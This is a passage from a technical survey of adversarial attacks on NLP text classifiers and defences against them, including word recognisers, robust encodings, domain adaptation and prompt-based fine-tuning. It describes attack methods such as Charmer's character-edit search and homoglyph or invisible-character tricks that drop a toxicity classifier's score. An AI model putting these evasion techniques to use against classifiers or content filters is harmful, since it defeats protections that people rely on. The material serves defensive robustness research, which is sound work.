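Pruthi and colleagues put a word recogniser in front of the classifier. It describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and how many times each letter appears in between. "Beuatiful" and "beautiful" have the same description, so swapping two inner letters has no effect. A small recurrent network reads the descriptions for the whole sentence and predicts the intended word at each position. The developer can train the network without labels by misspelling ordinary text and training it to restore the original.

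The main recogniser can output 10,000 different words. When it can't identify a word, it can leave the word unchanged, replace it with the neutral word "a", or send it to a second recogniser with a vocabulary of 78,470 words. The table compares these options with After the Deadline, an open-source spell-checker. "Distinct results" is the average number of different inputs that reach BERT for every 100 possible edits to a word.

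| Placed before BERT | Words wrong | Distinct results | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, one edit | Accuracy, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| After the Deadline | 11.2% | – | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, word unchanged | 10.2% | 30.3 | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser | 6.9% | 14.7 | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 10.6% | 11.3 | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

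A recogniser that writes "a" for every word it can't identify was more robust than the most accurate recogniser, because it turns many misspellings into the same input and leaves the attacker fewer results to choose from. It also loses information, which matters more on tasks that depend on names. When BERT had to judge whether two sentences were paraphrases, this recogniser cut accuracy on unattacked text from 89% to 84% because it altered correctly spelt names.

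### One code for many spellings

A corrector may guess differently for each typo, and nobody can check every combination of typos in a sentence. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, allowed the attacker one edit in every word, which gives "the movie was miserable" 431,842,320 altered versions. Under this attack, BERT with the word recogniser scored 53.2% on SST-2. Their own defence replaces words with codes:

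1. Take 100,000 frequent words and link any two that share a possible typo. "At" and "aunt" are linked because both can become "aut".
2. Sort linked words into clusters, and use the most frequent word in each cluster as its code.
3. Give each typo the code of the most frequent word it could have come from.
4. Replace anything else with the marker that BERT uses for a hidden word.
5. Fine-tune BERT on the coded text.

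The difficulty is in choosing the clusters. If all words shared one code, no typo could change the input, but the classifier would have nothing to go on. If every word had its own code, the text would keep its full meaning, but typos could easily change the codes. Jones and colleagues look for clusters with a high value of

Φ = *γ* · Fid + (1 − *γ*) · Stab

Stab (stability) is −Σ *ρ*(*w*)·|*B*(*w*)|, where *ρ*(*w*) is how often word *w* occurs and |*B*(*w*)| is the number of different codes that its allowed versions can receive. Fid (fidelity) penalises clusters that merge words. By its definition, the penalty for merging two words with frequencies *p* and *q* is 2*pq*/(*p* + *q*). This is 0.01 if both words have a frequency of 0.01, but only about 0.0002 if one has 0.01 and the other 0.0001. The method therefore tends to merge rare words into common ones and keep common words apart. The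 weight *γ* was 0.3 in the main experiments.

Two thirds of SST-2 reviews have only one coded form, whatever typos the attacker makes, and most of the rest have only a few. The defender can therefore run the classifier on every form a review can take. This makes the method a certified defence, because its measured accuracy is exact for the allowed typos, while accuracy under a greedy attack is only an estimate.

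With the codes, exact accuracy averaged 71.3% over six GLUE tasks. Under a limited search for typos, BERT with the word recogniser averaged 35.3% and undefended BERT 6.6%. The codes lowered average clean accuracy substantially, from 86.2% to 76.1%, although the recogniser also lowered it, to 78.2%. A developer can build the codes once and reuse them for any task, but has to fine-tune each classifier on coded text.

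### When the attacker ignores the limits

These two defences are the main reason many people believe character attacks are easy to stop. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, tested that belief with a stronger attack called Charmer. Unlike DeepWordBug, Charmer tests each edit before making it. It ranks character positions by putting a space at each one and measuring the change in loss. At the top 20 positions, it tries deletions and every character in the dataset's alphabet, and keeps the edit that raises the loss most. It then ranks the positions again and repeats, up to 10 times on SST-2.

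Charmer fooled undefended BERT on every SST-2 text that BERT had classified correctly, with an average of 1.5 character edits. TextFooler succeeded on 95.2% of the texts and changed the equivalent of 17 characters. Against Llama 2, a much larger language model, Charmer succeeded on 95.5% of texts.

Earlier tests of the recogniser and the codes restricted the attacker, partly because of research on how people read jumbled words. Abad Rocamora and colleagues collected five such restrictions and removed them one at a time. The table gives Charmer's success rates on SST-2.

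| Limits on the attacker | Word recogniser | Robust encodings |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 70.3% | 1.0% |
| May edit a word twice | 74.1% | 5.5% |
| May edit words under four letters | 74.6% | 1.0% |
| May edit the last letter | 93.9% | 71.7% |
| May edit the first letter | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| May use characters other than lowercase English letters | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

The codes can fail when an attacker inserts a space, because the defence then has to code "miser able" as two words. The defence also replaces any fragment that matches no listed word or typo with the hidden-word marker, so an attacker can use odd characters to blank out an important word. The guarantee still holds for the typos it covers, as the 1.0% suggests, but real attackers can make other changes, such as the spaces TextBugger was already inserting in 2018.

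Some of the limits also help preserve a text's meaning. An attacker who may edit short words can turn "not" into "now", so the 100% figures probably include texts that a reader would classify differently from the originals. This doesn't explain the row for other characters, where the attacker still couldn't change short words or outer letters.

The evidence therefore does not support treating spelling correction as an easy fix. Much defence research still concentrates on synonyms. In *RTD-Guard*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) call word-level attacks the most prevalent threat to production systems because they balance effectiveness with stealth. They tested their detector, which looks for words that seem out of place, against four such attacks. Charmer's results on SST-2 cast doubt on this reasoning, since it succeeded more often than TextFooler and changed far less of the text. A typo may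 be easier to notice than a synonym, but that offers little protection if the classifier's owner relies on software to notice it.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

Some character changes are invisible to readers. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has separate numbers for the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а", which are called homoglyphs because they look the same in most fonts. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) replaced one "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter, and Google Translate gave the Russian word for "father" instead of "PayPal".

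They also used invisible characters. In one example, they inserted extra letters into "You are a coward and a fool", each followed by a backspace character that removes the letter from the display. The sentence looked unchanged, but a classifier's toxicity score for it fell from 96.8% to 8.2%. A single hidden change could substantially reduce a model's performance, and three were enough to break most of the models they tested.

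Software can remove many of these characters before the tokenizer runs, but no one filter deals with all of them. *Data interference* (2025) describes Unicode's normalisation forms, which combine or decompose character sequences so that equivalent ones match. They can merge the two ways of writing "é", as one character or as a letter plus an accent. They don't convert the Cyrillic "а" to the Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as different letters. The Unicode Consortium keeps a separate list of confusable characters, and *Weaponizing Unicodes with Deep Learning* (2020) explains how developers can use it to convert homoglyphs to a single encoding. Converting every text this way would damage genuine Russian.

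Boucher and colleagues also suggest turning the text into an image and reading it back with character-recognition software. This deals with any change that leaves the text looking normal to a reader, but it takes more computation and can introduce reading errors. Testing against these attacks is fairly easy, since TextAttack includes all four types they used: homoglyphs, invisible characters, deletions and reorderings.

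### Training on misspelt text

A developer can also train the classifier on misspellings instead of changing the input. Pruthi and colleagues found that this did little for BERT. Under their one-edit attack, accuracy was 45.8% with no defence, 41.0% after training on random misspellings and 47.0% after training on adversarial ones. The models learned their training examples well but still failed when the attack misspelt new words.

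Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) had better results with DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They added DeepWordBug's adversarial examples to the training data for Rotten Tomatoes, another name for the MR film reviews. The table compares this with PGD, which uses no misspelt text.

| Attack used in the test | No defence | Trained on DeepWordBug examples | PGD |
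|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 89.0% | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1% | 37.4% | 26.1% |
| PWWS | 20.4% | 26.1% | 26.7% |
| TextFooler | 17.8% | 22.4% | 19.9% |
| BAE | 31.4% | 34.7% | 33.7% |

Training on misspellings added 17 points against DeepWordBug but only 3 to 6 against the word-substitution attacks. PGD added about as much against PWWS and BAE, so part of the smaller gain may be a general effect of training on perturbed inputs. The gain against DeepWordBug may not come entirely from seeing misspellings either. Raina and colleagues reached 35.2% without training on misspelt text by dividing the logits by a temperature of 200 during training, although results varied a lot between runs.

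Protection carried over even less when Abad Rocamora and colleagues adversarially trained BERT on SST-2 with Charmer's single-character edits. The success rate of a one-edit Charmer attack fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, while TextFooler's stayed at 95.2%. Clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.2%. Training instead on TextGrad, a gradient-based word-substitution attack, lowered TextFooler's success rate to 71.4% but raised Charmer's slightly, to 67.3%. It also cut clean accuracy to 80.9%. A good score against synonym swaps is therefore poor evidence that a model can handle misspellings, and vice versa.

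Taking clean accuracy into account, Charmer training raised accuracy under the one-edit attack from about 33% to 69%. That is much better than Pruthi and colleagues' result, perhaps because the training used a stronger search for harmful edits. It is the most promising result for training on misspelt text, but the test used the same attack as the training and allowed only one edit, while the full version of Charmer allows up to ten.

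## Can domain adaptation protect a classifier?

Adversarial training often protects a model only against changes like those it trained on. Domain adaptation may overcome this limit by training the model to represent altered and ordinary texts similarly, in the hope that it will do the same with kinds of alteration it has never seen.

A domain is a source of texts with its own vocabulary, length and style. A developer might have thousands of labelled film reviews (the source domain) but need a classifier for reviews of kitchen appliances (the target domain). The task is the same in both, but "quiet" may be praise for a dishwasher and a complaint about a thriller. Domain adaptation methods adapt a model from the source domain to the target domain when the developer has few or no target labels.

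To use domain adaptation as a defence, the developer treats unaltered texts as the source domain and attacked texts as the target domain. This fits Nguyen and Luu's finding that adversarial texts tend to produce unusual vectors. At prediction time, their defence moves each text's vector back towards the natural region before classifying it. Domain adaptation instead changes the model during training so that the two groups of vectors overlap.

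### How the methods bring two domains together

One method, which Ganin and colleagues described in 2016, adds a second classifier to the network. This domain classifier reads the vector that the model computes for a whole text (its features) and learns to predict which domain the text came from. Training passes its gradient back to the layers below with the sign reversed:

*θ* ← *θ* − *η*( ∂*L*ᵧ/∂*θ* − *λ* ∂*L*_d/∂*θ* )

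Here *θ* is the weights that produce the features, *η* is the learning rate, *L*ᵧ is the loss on the class labels, *L*_d is the domain classifier's loss, and *λ* sets how strongly that second loss affects the update. Because of the minus sign inside the brackets, each update makes the features more useful for predicting the label and less useful for telling the domains apart. The method is usually called domain-adversarial training, but its only adversary is the domain classifier, and it doesn't require attacked texts.

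A simpler approach has no second classifier. It adds a penalty for the distance between the two groups of features:

*L* = *L*ᵧ + *λL*_dist

Developers can measure that distance in several ways. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares averages:

MMD = ‖ mean of *φ*(*h*) over clean texts − mean of *φ*(*h*) over attacked texts ‖²

where *h* is a text's feature vector. If *φ* leaves *h* unchanged, the formula compares only the two average vectors, while other choices of *φ* also pick up differences in shape. CORAL (correlation alignment) compares covariance matrices, which record how each pair of features varies together. Optimal transport measures the least movement that would turn one set of vectors into the other.

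In further pre-training, the developer continues BERT's hidden-word training on unlabelled text from the target domain, then fine-tunes it on the labelled source data. For appliance reviews, this teaches the model how people write about dishwashers. To use this method as a defence, the developer would pre-train on attacked text. That could plausibly help with misspellings, because BERT has rarely seen their fragments in those combinations. It seems less promising against synonym swaps, because the substitutes are ordinary words that BERT already knows.

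### What the theory guarantees

The standard justification for these methods is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues. Let *ε*_S(*h*) and *ε*_T(*h*) be the error rates of a classifier *h* (the letter now stands for a classifier) on the source and target domains. Then

*ε*_T(*h*) ≤ *ε*_S(*h*) + *D* + *J*

*J* is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier of the same type can reach. *D* measures the distance between the domains. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers, between how often the two disagree on source texts and how often they disagree on target texts.

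The proof is short. Let *h*\* be the classifier that achieves *J*.

1. If *h* is wrong about a target text, then either *h*\* is wrong too or the two disagree. So *ε*_T(*h*) is at most *ε*_T(*h*\*) plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of *D*, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus *D*.
3. When they disagree on a source text, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most *ε*_S(*h*) + *ε*_S(*h*\*).

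Adding these up gives the bound, since *ε*_S(*h*\*) + *ε*_T(*h*\*) = *J*.

Ordinary training lowers *ε*_S and domain adaptation aims to lower *D*, but neither controls *J*. Suppose the model reduces each text to one number. Clean positive reviews land at +1 and clean negative ones at −1, but attacked positive reviews land at −1 and attacked negative ones at +1. If each domain has equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the two domains have the same distribution. Every distance between them is then zero, and a domain classifier does no better than chance. Yet a classifier that gets all the clean reviews right gets all the attacked ones wrong. The bound still holds, but only because *J* is 100%.

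An attacker creates a further problem. The bound is true of any target domain, including the texts that an attacker will produce against the finished model. But the developer can only measure the distance to the attacked texts used in training. Call the clean texts S, the training attacks T₀ and the later attacks T₁. Then

*D*(S, T₁) ≤ *D*(S, T₀) + *D*(T₀, T₁)

Training can shrink the distance from S to T₀, but it places no limit on the distance from T₀ to T₁. Unlike someone reviewing a dishwasher, an attacker chooses words to exploit the classifier's mistakes, trying hundreds of versions of a text and keeping one that it misclassifies. Since the theory doesn't guarantee protection, only tests can show whether a classifier has it.

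### The evidence from images

Most of the early tests used images. Song, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Generalization of Adversarial Training with Domain Adaptation*, started from adversarial training with FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step. They then penalised differences in means and covariances between the logits of clean and attacked images. They noted that even perfect alignment would not ensure that images with the same label end up close together, which is the problem in the example above, so they added a term that pulls each image towards the centre of its own class.

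The table gives their results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. PGD, which takes many steps, is the stronger attack. "Distance" is the MMD between clean and attacked images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, FGSM | Accuracy, PGD | Distance, FGSM | Distance, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.5% | 8.3% | 0.1% | 2.174 | 5.287 |
| Adversarial (FGSM) | 90.9% | 88.8% | 7.4% | 5.353 | 2.909 |
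| Adversarial plus domain adaptation | 85.5% | 78.2% | 68.6% | 0.005 | 0.019 |

Plain adversarial training protected the model almost exclusively against the attack used in training. Adding domain adaptation raised accuracy under PGD by 61 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 5. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs, where accuracy under PGD rose from 49.5% to 58.1%. When Song and colleagues trained with PGD itself, domain adaptation still helped on CIFAR-10 but slightly lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST. Domain adaptation seems to help most when the training attack is weak.

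However, the distance between domains is a poor guide to robustness. Adversarial training raised accuracy under FGSM from 8.3% to 88.8%, yet the distance more than doubled. Part of the increase in distance may be due to scale, since a model with larger logits will have larger distances.

### A direct test on text

*SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to word substitutions. It attacks a tenth of the training texts once, at the start, and then trains the classifier on clean texts with a penalty on the distance between clean and attacked features. In the main version, the classification loss uses no attacked texts, so the model isn't trained directly on their labels. The penalty only pushes their features, as a group, to resemble those of clean texts.

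The table shows BERT's accuracy on the MR film reviews. All the defences except FreeLB++ used texts altered by TextFooler. The TextBugger attack in this test only replaces words. It takes its substitutes from embeddings that can place antonyms close together, so some of its changes probably alter the meaning.

| Defence | Clean | PWWS | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
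| None | 86.0% | 21.2% | 32.6% | 13.8% | 5.8% |
| Classification loss on attacked texts | 86.8%* | 25.8% | 34.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| FreeLB++ | 84.2% | 26.6% | 32.4% | 16.4% | 3.8% |
| CORAL penalty | 86.0% | 27.0% | 37.8% | 21.0% | 10.2% |
| Optimal transport penalty | 85.6% | 37.4% | 35.6% | 28.6% | 13.4% |
| MMD penalty | 85.8% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 39.0% | 28.6% |

\* 86.4% in the TextBugger test.

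The MMD penalty nearly tripled accuracy under TextFooler and barely reduced clean accuracy. With 500 test texts, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so chance can't explain the gain. The protection also carried over from one attack to another, which is the main attraction of the approach. Models trained on texts from PWWS, BERT-Attack or TextBugger scored between 38% and 40% under TextFooler, although for a typical word, any two attacks' lists of substitutes share only 1.6% to 10.4% of their combined entries.

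The method transferred better than A2T did on the same dataset, and it took less computation than training with large embedding perturbations. Generating the attacked texts and training on them took 3.4 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, while FreeLB++, which uses large perturbations, took 12.7 times as long.

Formento and colleagues froze the first 11 layers of BERT when they trained with MMD, but trained every layer in the baselines they list, so some of the gain could come from keeping those layers as Google trained them. Their test with the MMD penalty set to zero doesn't settle this, because its scores are identical to those of the ordinary undefended model.

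Results were also less steady on AG News. Training with TextFooler's examples and MMD raised accuracy under TextFooler from 30.4% to 69.4%. But when the training examples came from PWWS, accuracy under PWWS fell from 56.2% to 45.0%, so the defence needs careful checking on each dataset. Formento and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty ignores classes, so it can pull attacked positive reviews towards clean negative ones. This limitation may have contributed to the drop.

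### When the attacker searches differently

All the attacked texts in the training data came from a ranked search like TextFooler's, so Formento and colleagues also tried other searches on MR. Beam search tracks several partly altered versions of a text at once, and plain greedy search picks the best replacement at any position without following a fixed ranking.

| Defence | Beam search | Plain greedy search |
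|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 10.2% |
| Adversarial training on TextFooler texts | 23.6% | 12.6% |
| MMD penalty | 28.2% | 27.4% |

The defended model lost more than 10 points just because the attacker looked for words in a different order. Under beam search, its lead over plain adversarial training was only 4.6 points, which could be due to chance. Accuracy also fell from 39.4% to 32.6% when TextFooler could consider 100 substitutes per word instead of 50. These results show the gap between T₀ and T₁ in practice. The defence did protect the model, but part of that protection depended on the attacker searching much as the defender had.

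Formento and colleagues found some protection against changes that the training did not include. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 58.8% under character insertion and from 36.0% to 51.0% under punctuation insertion. Adversarial training on TextFooler texts gave no gain in either test. These attacks are mild compared with Charmer, though. Undefended BERT still classified almost half of the reviews correctly under character insertion.

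Generating new adversarial examples in every training pass, instead of once at the start, brought no significant improvement. This result counts against the worry that examples become outdated as the model changes during training. Varying the examples may matter more than refreshing them, because each new batch came from the same kind of search.

### Natural shift is a different test

A model that performs well on an unfamiliar dataset may still be vulnerable to attack. In *Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust*, Raman, Maini and colleagues (2023) measured performance on unfamiliar datasets using five collections of positive and negative reviews: SST-2, Amazon product reviews, IMDB, Movie Rationales (another set of film reviews) and Rotten Tomatoes. They fine-tuned RoBERTa separately on 1,000 examples from each collection and tested every resulting model on all five.

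They compared standard fine-tuning with prompt-based fine-tuning, in which the model answers by filling a blank in a text template. A third method trains the new classification layer by itself before fine-tuning the whole model. Their headline average for the prompt-based method, 89.65%, covers all 25 combinations, including the five in which the training and test texts came from the same collection. Separating those five gives a clearer picture:

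| Method | Same collection | Different collection | All 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 91.32% | 86.69% | 87.61% |
| Classification layer first | 91.84% | 87.45% | 88.32% |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | 91.60% | 89.16% | 89.65% |

The prompt-based method beat standard fine-tuning by 2 points overall and by 2.5 points on unfamiliar collections, where it was ahead in all 20 combinations of training and test collections. Its score fell by 2.4 points on a new collection, about half the drop for standard fine-tuning. The largest difference, 4.4 points, came from training on Movie Rationales and testing on Rotten Tomatoes. Four of the five collections are film reviews, and SST-2 takes its sentences from Rotten Tomatoes, so some of these shifts between collections are small.

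Attacks reduce accuracy far more than natural shifts do. In the same work, TextFooler cut the accuracy of a RoBERTa model with standard fine-tuning on SST-2 from 93.6% to 40.2%. A method can therefore recover half the accuracy lost to a natural shift and still leave most of the loss from an attack.

Improvements in cross-domain generalisation don't reliably bring robustness to attacks, or vice versa. Yoo and Qi reported that A2T also improved cross-domain generalisation, despite its patchy protection against new attacks. *On the Robustness of Domain Adaption to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) examines attacks on networks built for domain adaptation, and its defence is to mix adversarial examples into their training data.

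Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized but not Robust*, measured how well the same models handled unfamiliar datasets and altered text. When they added five datasets to the training data for a question-answering version of BERT, its share of exactly correct answers on six unfamiliar datasets rose from 32.9% to 42.7%. On familiar questions with typos, synonym swaps and similar changes, it rose only from 59.5% to 61.0%. These changes followed fixed rules, so they are a much weaker test than an attack that searches for the model's mistakes. In a separate test with such an attack, the average number of queries needed to fool the model rose from 19.6 to 22.0.

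Gokhale and colleagues also tested data filtering, which discards the training examples that simple models find easy. On SNLI, the sentence-pair task, they kept only a tenth of the data. Average accuracy on unfamiliar test sets rose from 61.7% to 65.8%, while accuracy on altered SNLI texts fell from 79.7% to 64.3%. They concluded that filtering harms robustness, but filtering also cut accuracy on unaltered SNLI texts from 89.6% to 62.6%. The filtered model's performance drop rate was slightly negative, compared with 11% for the unfiltered model. It therefore scored low on altered texts because it had become worse at the task, and the low score is little evidence that the alterations hurt it more than the unfiltered model.

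## Why would fine-tuning through a prompt make a model more robust?

Prompt-based fine-tuning handled unfamiliar reviews better than standard fine-tuning did, but Raman and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well it withstands attacks. Their method, Model-tuning Via Prompts (MVP), changes only how the model gives its answer. In their 2023 tests, it beat several kinds of adversarial training without using altered texts, perturbed embeddings, spelling correction or any other obvious defence.

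In prompt-based fine-tuning, the developer adds a few fixed words to every text and then updates all of the model's weights, about 124 million in the base version of RoBERTa. Soft prompt tuning instead freezes those weights and trains only some added input vectors. Twenty vectors of 768 numbers each would give 15,360 trainable numbers. *A Prompting-based Approach for Adversarial Example Generation and Robustness Enhancement* (2022) also uses prompts for defence, but to build extra training inputs.

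MVP fine-tunes the whole model through a prompt, using the full training set. Earlier researchers had either fine-tuned whole models through prompts on only a few examples, or used prompts with full training sets but kept the models frozen. Raman and colleagues suspect that nobody had combined whole-model prompt-based fine-tuning with full training sets because doing so barely improves clean accuracy.

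### How MVP classifies one review

To classify the review "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality," MVP adds a template such as "This movie is ____" and has the model fill the blank. RoBERTa, like BERT, learns to predict hidden words during pretraining, so before fine-tuning it already has an output layer that gives every word piece in its vocabulary a logit.

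The developer picks candidate answers for each class and ignores all the other logits. The positive class might have "great", "good" and "amazing", and the negative class "terrible", "bad" and "awful". Each class takes the highest logit among its candidates. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that "good" leads the positive words with 4.0 and "bad" leads the negative words with 7.2. A second template, "The statement is ____", might give 5.0 and 6.0. MVP averages over the templates, which gives 4.5 for positive and 6.6 for negative, so the answer is "negative". In general, with *T* templates, the score of class *c* is

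*s*(*c*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ max over *a* in *A*(*c*) of *z*ₜ(*a*)

where *A*(*c*) is the set of candidate answers for the class and *z*ₜ(*a*) is the logit of answer *a* under template *t*.

The main experiments used four templates and one candidate per class, normally the class name. For AG News, the templates included "A ____ news" and "Category: ____", and the candidates were "politics", "business", "sports" and "technology". Some templates came before the text and others after it.

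### Results with RoBERTa

The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test texts from each dataset, averaged over three training runs. BoolQ is a set of yes/no questions, each with a passage that contains the answer. "One-step" means adversarial training that moves the embeddings once, by at most 1, in the direction that raises the loss. When Raman and colleagues combined it with MVP, they did not move the template's embeddings. The misspelling attack is from Pruthi and colleagues.

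| Dataset and test | Standard | Standard + one-step | FreeLB++ | InfoBERT | MVP | MVP + one-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, clean | 80.6% | 78.9% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 82.0% | 81.1% |
| BoolQ, TextFooler | 28.2% | 39.0% | 37.2% | 38.0% | 42.9% | 52.2% |
| BoolQ, misspellings | 42.9% | 47.4% | 46.6% | 47.3% | 51.6% | 59.7% |
| SST-2, clean | 93.6% | 93.6% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 93.9% | 93.8% |
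| SST-2, TextFooler | 40.2% | 44.0% | 43.4% | 43.6% | 46.9% | 53.8% |
| SST-2, misspellings | 45.2% | 49.3% | 50.4% | 47.1% | 50.5% | 54.9% |
| AG News, clean | 94.5% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.5% | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 42.9% | 47.7% | 46.9% | 48.0% | 51.5% | 62.7% |
| AG News, misspellings | 76.8% | 78.6% | 80.1% | 80.4% | 82.7% | 86.6% |

Raman and colleagues also ran BERT-Attack and a version of TextBugger that only replaces words. Across all four attacks, MVP beat standard fine-tuning by about 8 points on average, with gains of 11 on BoolQ, 7 on AG News and 6 on SST-2. MVP helped against both synonym swaps and misspellings, even though the model never trained on misspelt text. In other studies, training on synonym swaps did little to protect against character changes.

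MVP's lead over adversarial training is smaller. Raman and colleagues put it at 3.5 points on average. Against the best of their four adversarial-training baselines in each test, it averages 2.7 points and ranges from 0.1 to 4.2. Sampling error with 1,000 texts is about 3 points, so some of these leads could individually be due to chance, but MVP was ahead in all 12 tests.

A better reason to doubt the comparison with FreeLB++ is that the defence raised BERT's accuracy on AG News under TextFooler by 32 points in the benchmark by Li and colleagues, but by only 6 points, from 37.5% to 43.5%, when Raman and colleagues ran it. They describe using 10 steps, whereas Li and colleagues used 30 on this dataset, and other details of the training and attack may also differ. MVP scored 46.3%, which beat their version of FreeLB++ but might not beat a better-trained one.

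The evidence that MVP combines well with adversarial training is stronger. Single-step adversarial training added an average of 4.9 points to the standard model and 6.4 points to MVP, so the two gains seem to come from different sources. On DBPedia14, which sorts texts into 14 categories, accuracy under TextFooler was 43.8% with standard fine-tuning, 56.1% with the single step, 57.2% with MVP and 82.7% with both. On MRPC, where the task is to decide whether two sentences are paraphrases, the results ranged only from 41.5% to 46.6%.

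### Other models and the computing cost

MVP also helped BERT by an average of 6 points over the same 12 tests. With GPT-2, which predicts the next word and so needs the blank at the end, the results were more mixed. Accuracy on AG News under TextFooler rose from 27.6% to 31.4%, while single-step adversarial training without a prompt reached 39.6%. On BoolQ, accuracy under attack rose from 20.2% to 28.7%, but clean accuracy also rose from 61.0% to 72.5%, so part of that gain comes from MVP being better at the task.

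Higher clean accuracy can't explain MVP's gain in robustness for RoBERTa. Raman and colleagues trained MVP and standard models on different fractions of the BoolQ and AG News training data, and found that MVP was more robust at the same clean accuracy. With 5% of the AG News training data, MVP was about as robust as a standard model trained on all of it.

Training MVP takes about twice as much computation as standard fine-tuning. Raman and colleagues put adversarial training at 5 to 10 times as much, but FreeLB took only about two to three times as long in Wang and Lin's timings.

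Unlike adversarial training, MVP also makes each prediction slower. In a test on 2,000 IMDB reviews, a standard model took 23.3 seconds, MVP with one template took 24.5 seconds, and MVP with four templates took 35.7 seconds, about 50% longer than the standard model.

### What the extra templates add

The main results combine two changes: the model answers by filling a blank, and it averages its answers over four templates. Raman and colleagues varied the number of templates and measured accuracy under TextFooler:

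| Method | BoolQ | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| MVP, 1 template | 35.9% | 48.6% |
| MVP, 2 templates | 37.4% | 50.8% |
| MVP, 3 templates | 40.8% | 48.4% |
| MVP, 4 templates | 42.9% | 51.4% |
| MVP, 4 templates, 4 candidates per class | 46.1% | 54.0% |

On BoolQ, each of the four templates alone scored between 35.9% and 38.5%, averaging 37.2%. A typical single template therefore accounts for about 9 of the 14.7 points that MVP gained, and combining the templates accounts for about 6. On AG News, the extra templates added about 3 points, and the improvement wasn't steady.

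The wording of the prompt template hardly matters. A template containing only the blank scored 36.1% on BoolQ, and the nonsense template "Ruby emerald ____" scored 36.8%. A good choice of words can make a large difference when prompting a frozen model, but fine-tuning can teach the model to use almost any template.

Averaging can help because an attack has to overturn the combined result. Suppose the correct class leads by 4, 2, 1 and 2 under the four templates, and a synonym swap turns the first lead into a deficit of 1 without changing the others. The swap would fool a model that used only the first template, but the average lead is still 1. The model also trains on all the templates, so part of the benefit may come from training. Another possibility is masking, where averaging makes adversarial examples harder for the attack to find but doesn't remove them.

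Averaging isn't specific to prompts, so a fairer comparison would also average several standard classifiers. Raman and colleagues did not try this. Their four-template result shows that prompting and averaging together work better than one standard classifier, but the single-template result is a better measure of what the prompt contributes.

### Do random weights make the standard model fragile?

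Raman and colleagues tested three explanations for MVP's robustness. One is that standard fine-tuning damages the model because it adds weights with random starting values. To see how this could happen, let *h* be the vector that represents a text and let each class have a weight vector *w*, so that the class's logit is *w* · *h*. With two classes, the gradient of the loss with respect to *h* is

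∂*L*/∂*h* = (1 − *p*)(*w*_wrong − *w*_right)

where *p* is the probability of the correct class. Training changes the layers below so that *h* moves in the opposite direction, towards *w*_right and away from *w*_wrong. If both vectors are random, this direction has nothing to do with what the text means. The factor 1 − *p* is also large early in training, before the weights have had time to improve. The first updates may therefore distort what the model learned from unlabelled text. With MVP, the two vectors are the ones the model already uses to predict words like "positive" and "negative", so there is less reason to expect damage.

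RoBERTa's standard classifier has a lot of random weights. Before the final layer there is another new layer, a matrix of 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. Raman and colleagues built four variants to find out how much the new weights matter:

- ProjectCLS drops the large matrix and keeps only a small random final layer.
- CLSPrompt has no random weights. It reads the logits of the candidate answers, as MVP does, but at the special position at the start of the text that standard classifiers use.
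- LPFT (linear probing, then fine-tuning) has no large matrix. It trains the final layer on the frozen model first, so that the layer is no longer random when full fine-tuning begins.
- DenseLPFT does the same but puts the large random matrix back.

The table shows accuracy under TextFooler. The counts are for BoolQ and leave out a few added constants.

| Method | Random weights | BoolQ | AG News |
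|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 591,360 | 28.2% | 42.9% |
| DenseLPFT | 589,824 | 33.9% | 44.2% |
| ProjectCLS | 1,536 | 37.4% | 46.7% |
| LPFT | 0 | 37.5% | 46.5% |
| CLSPrompt | 0 | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| MVP, 1 template | 0 | 35.9% | 48.6% |

All four variants were more robust than standard fine-tuning, which supports the explanation, but the effect is smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text reports average gains of about 8 points for ProjectCLS and CLSPrompt, but they gained that much only on BoolQ, and about 4 points on AG News. It also reports a gain of over 10 points for DenseLPFT, while the results table gives 5.7 on BoolQ and 1.3 on AG News.

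The theory also doesn't easily explain why DenseLPFT helps at all. DenseLPFT starts with almost as many random weights as the standard model, and a matrix below its pre-trained final layer scrambles the vectors that layer was fitted to. The number of random weights can't be the only thing that matters, unless the gain is partly random variation between training runs.

BERT's standard classifier has no large random matrix, yet MVP still gained an average of 6 points with BERT, compared with 8 with RoBERTa. Much of the gain therefore needs another explanation, and averaging over four templates is an obvious candidate.

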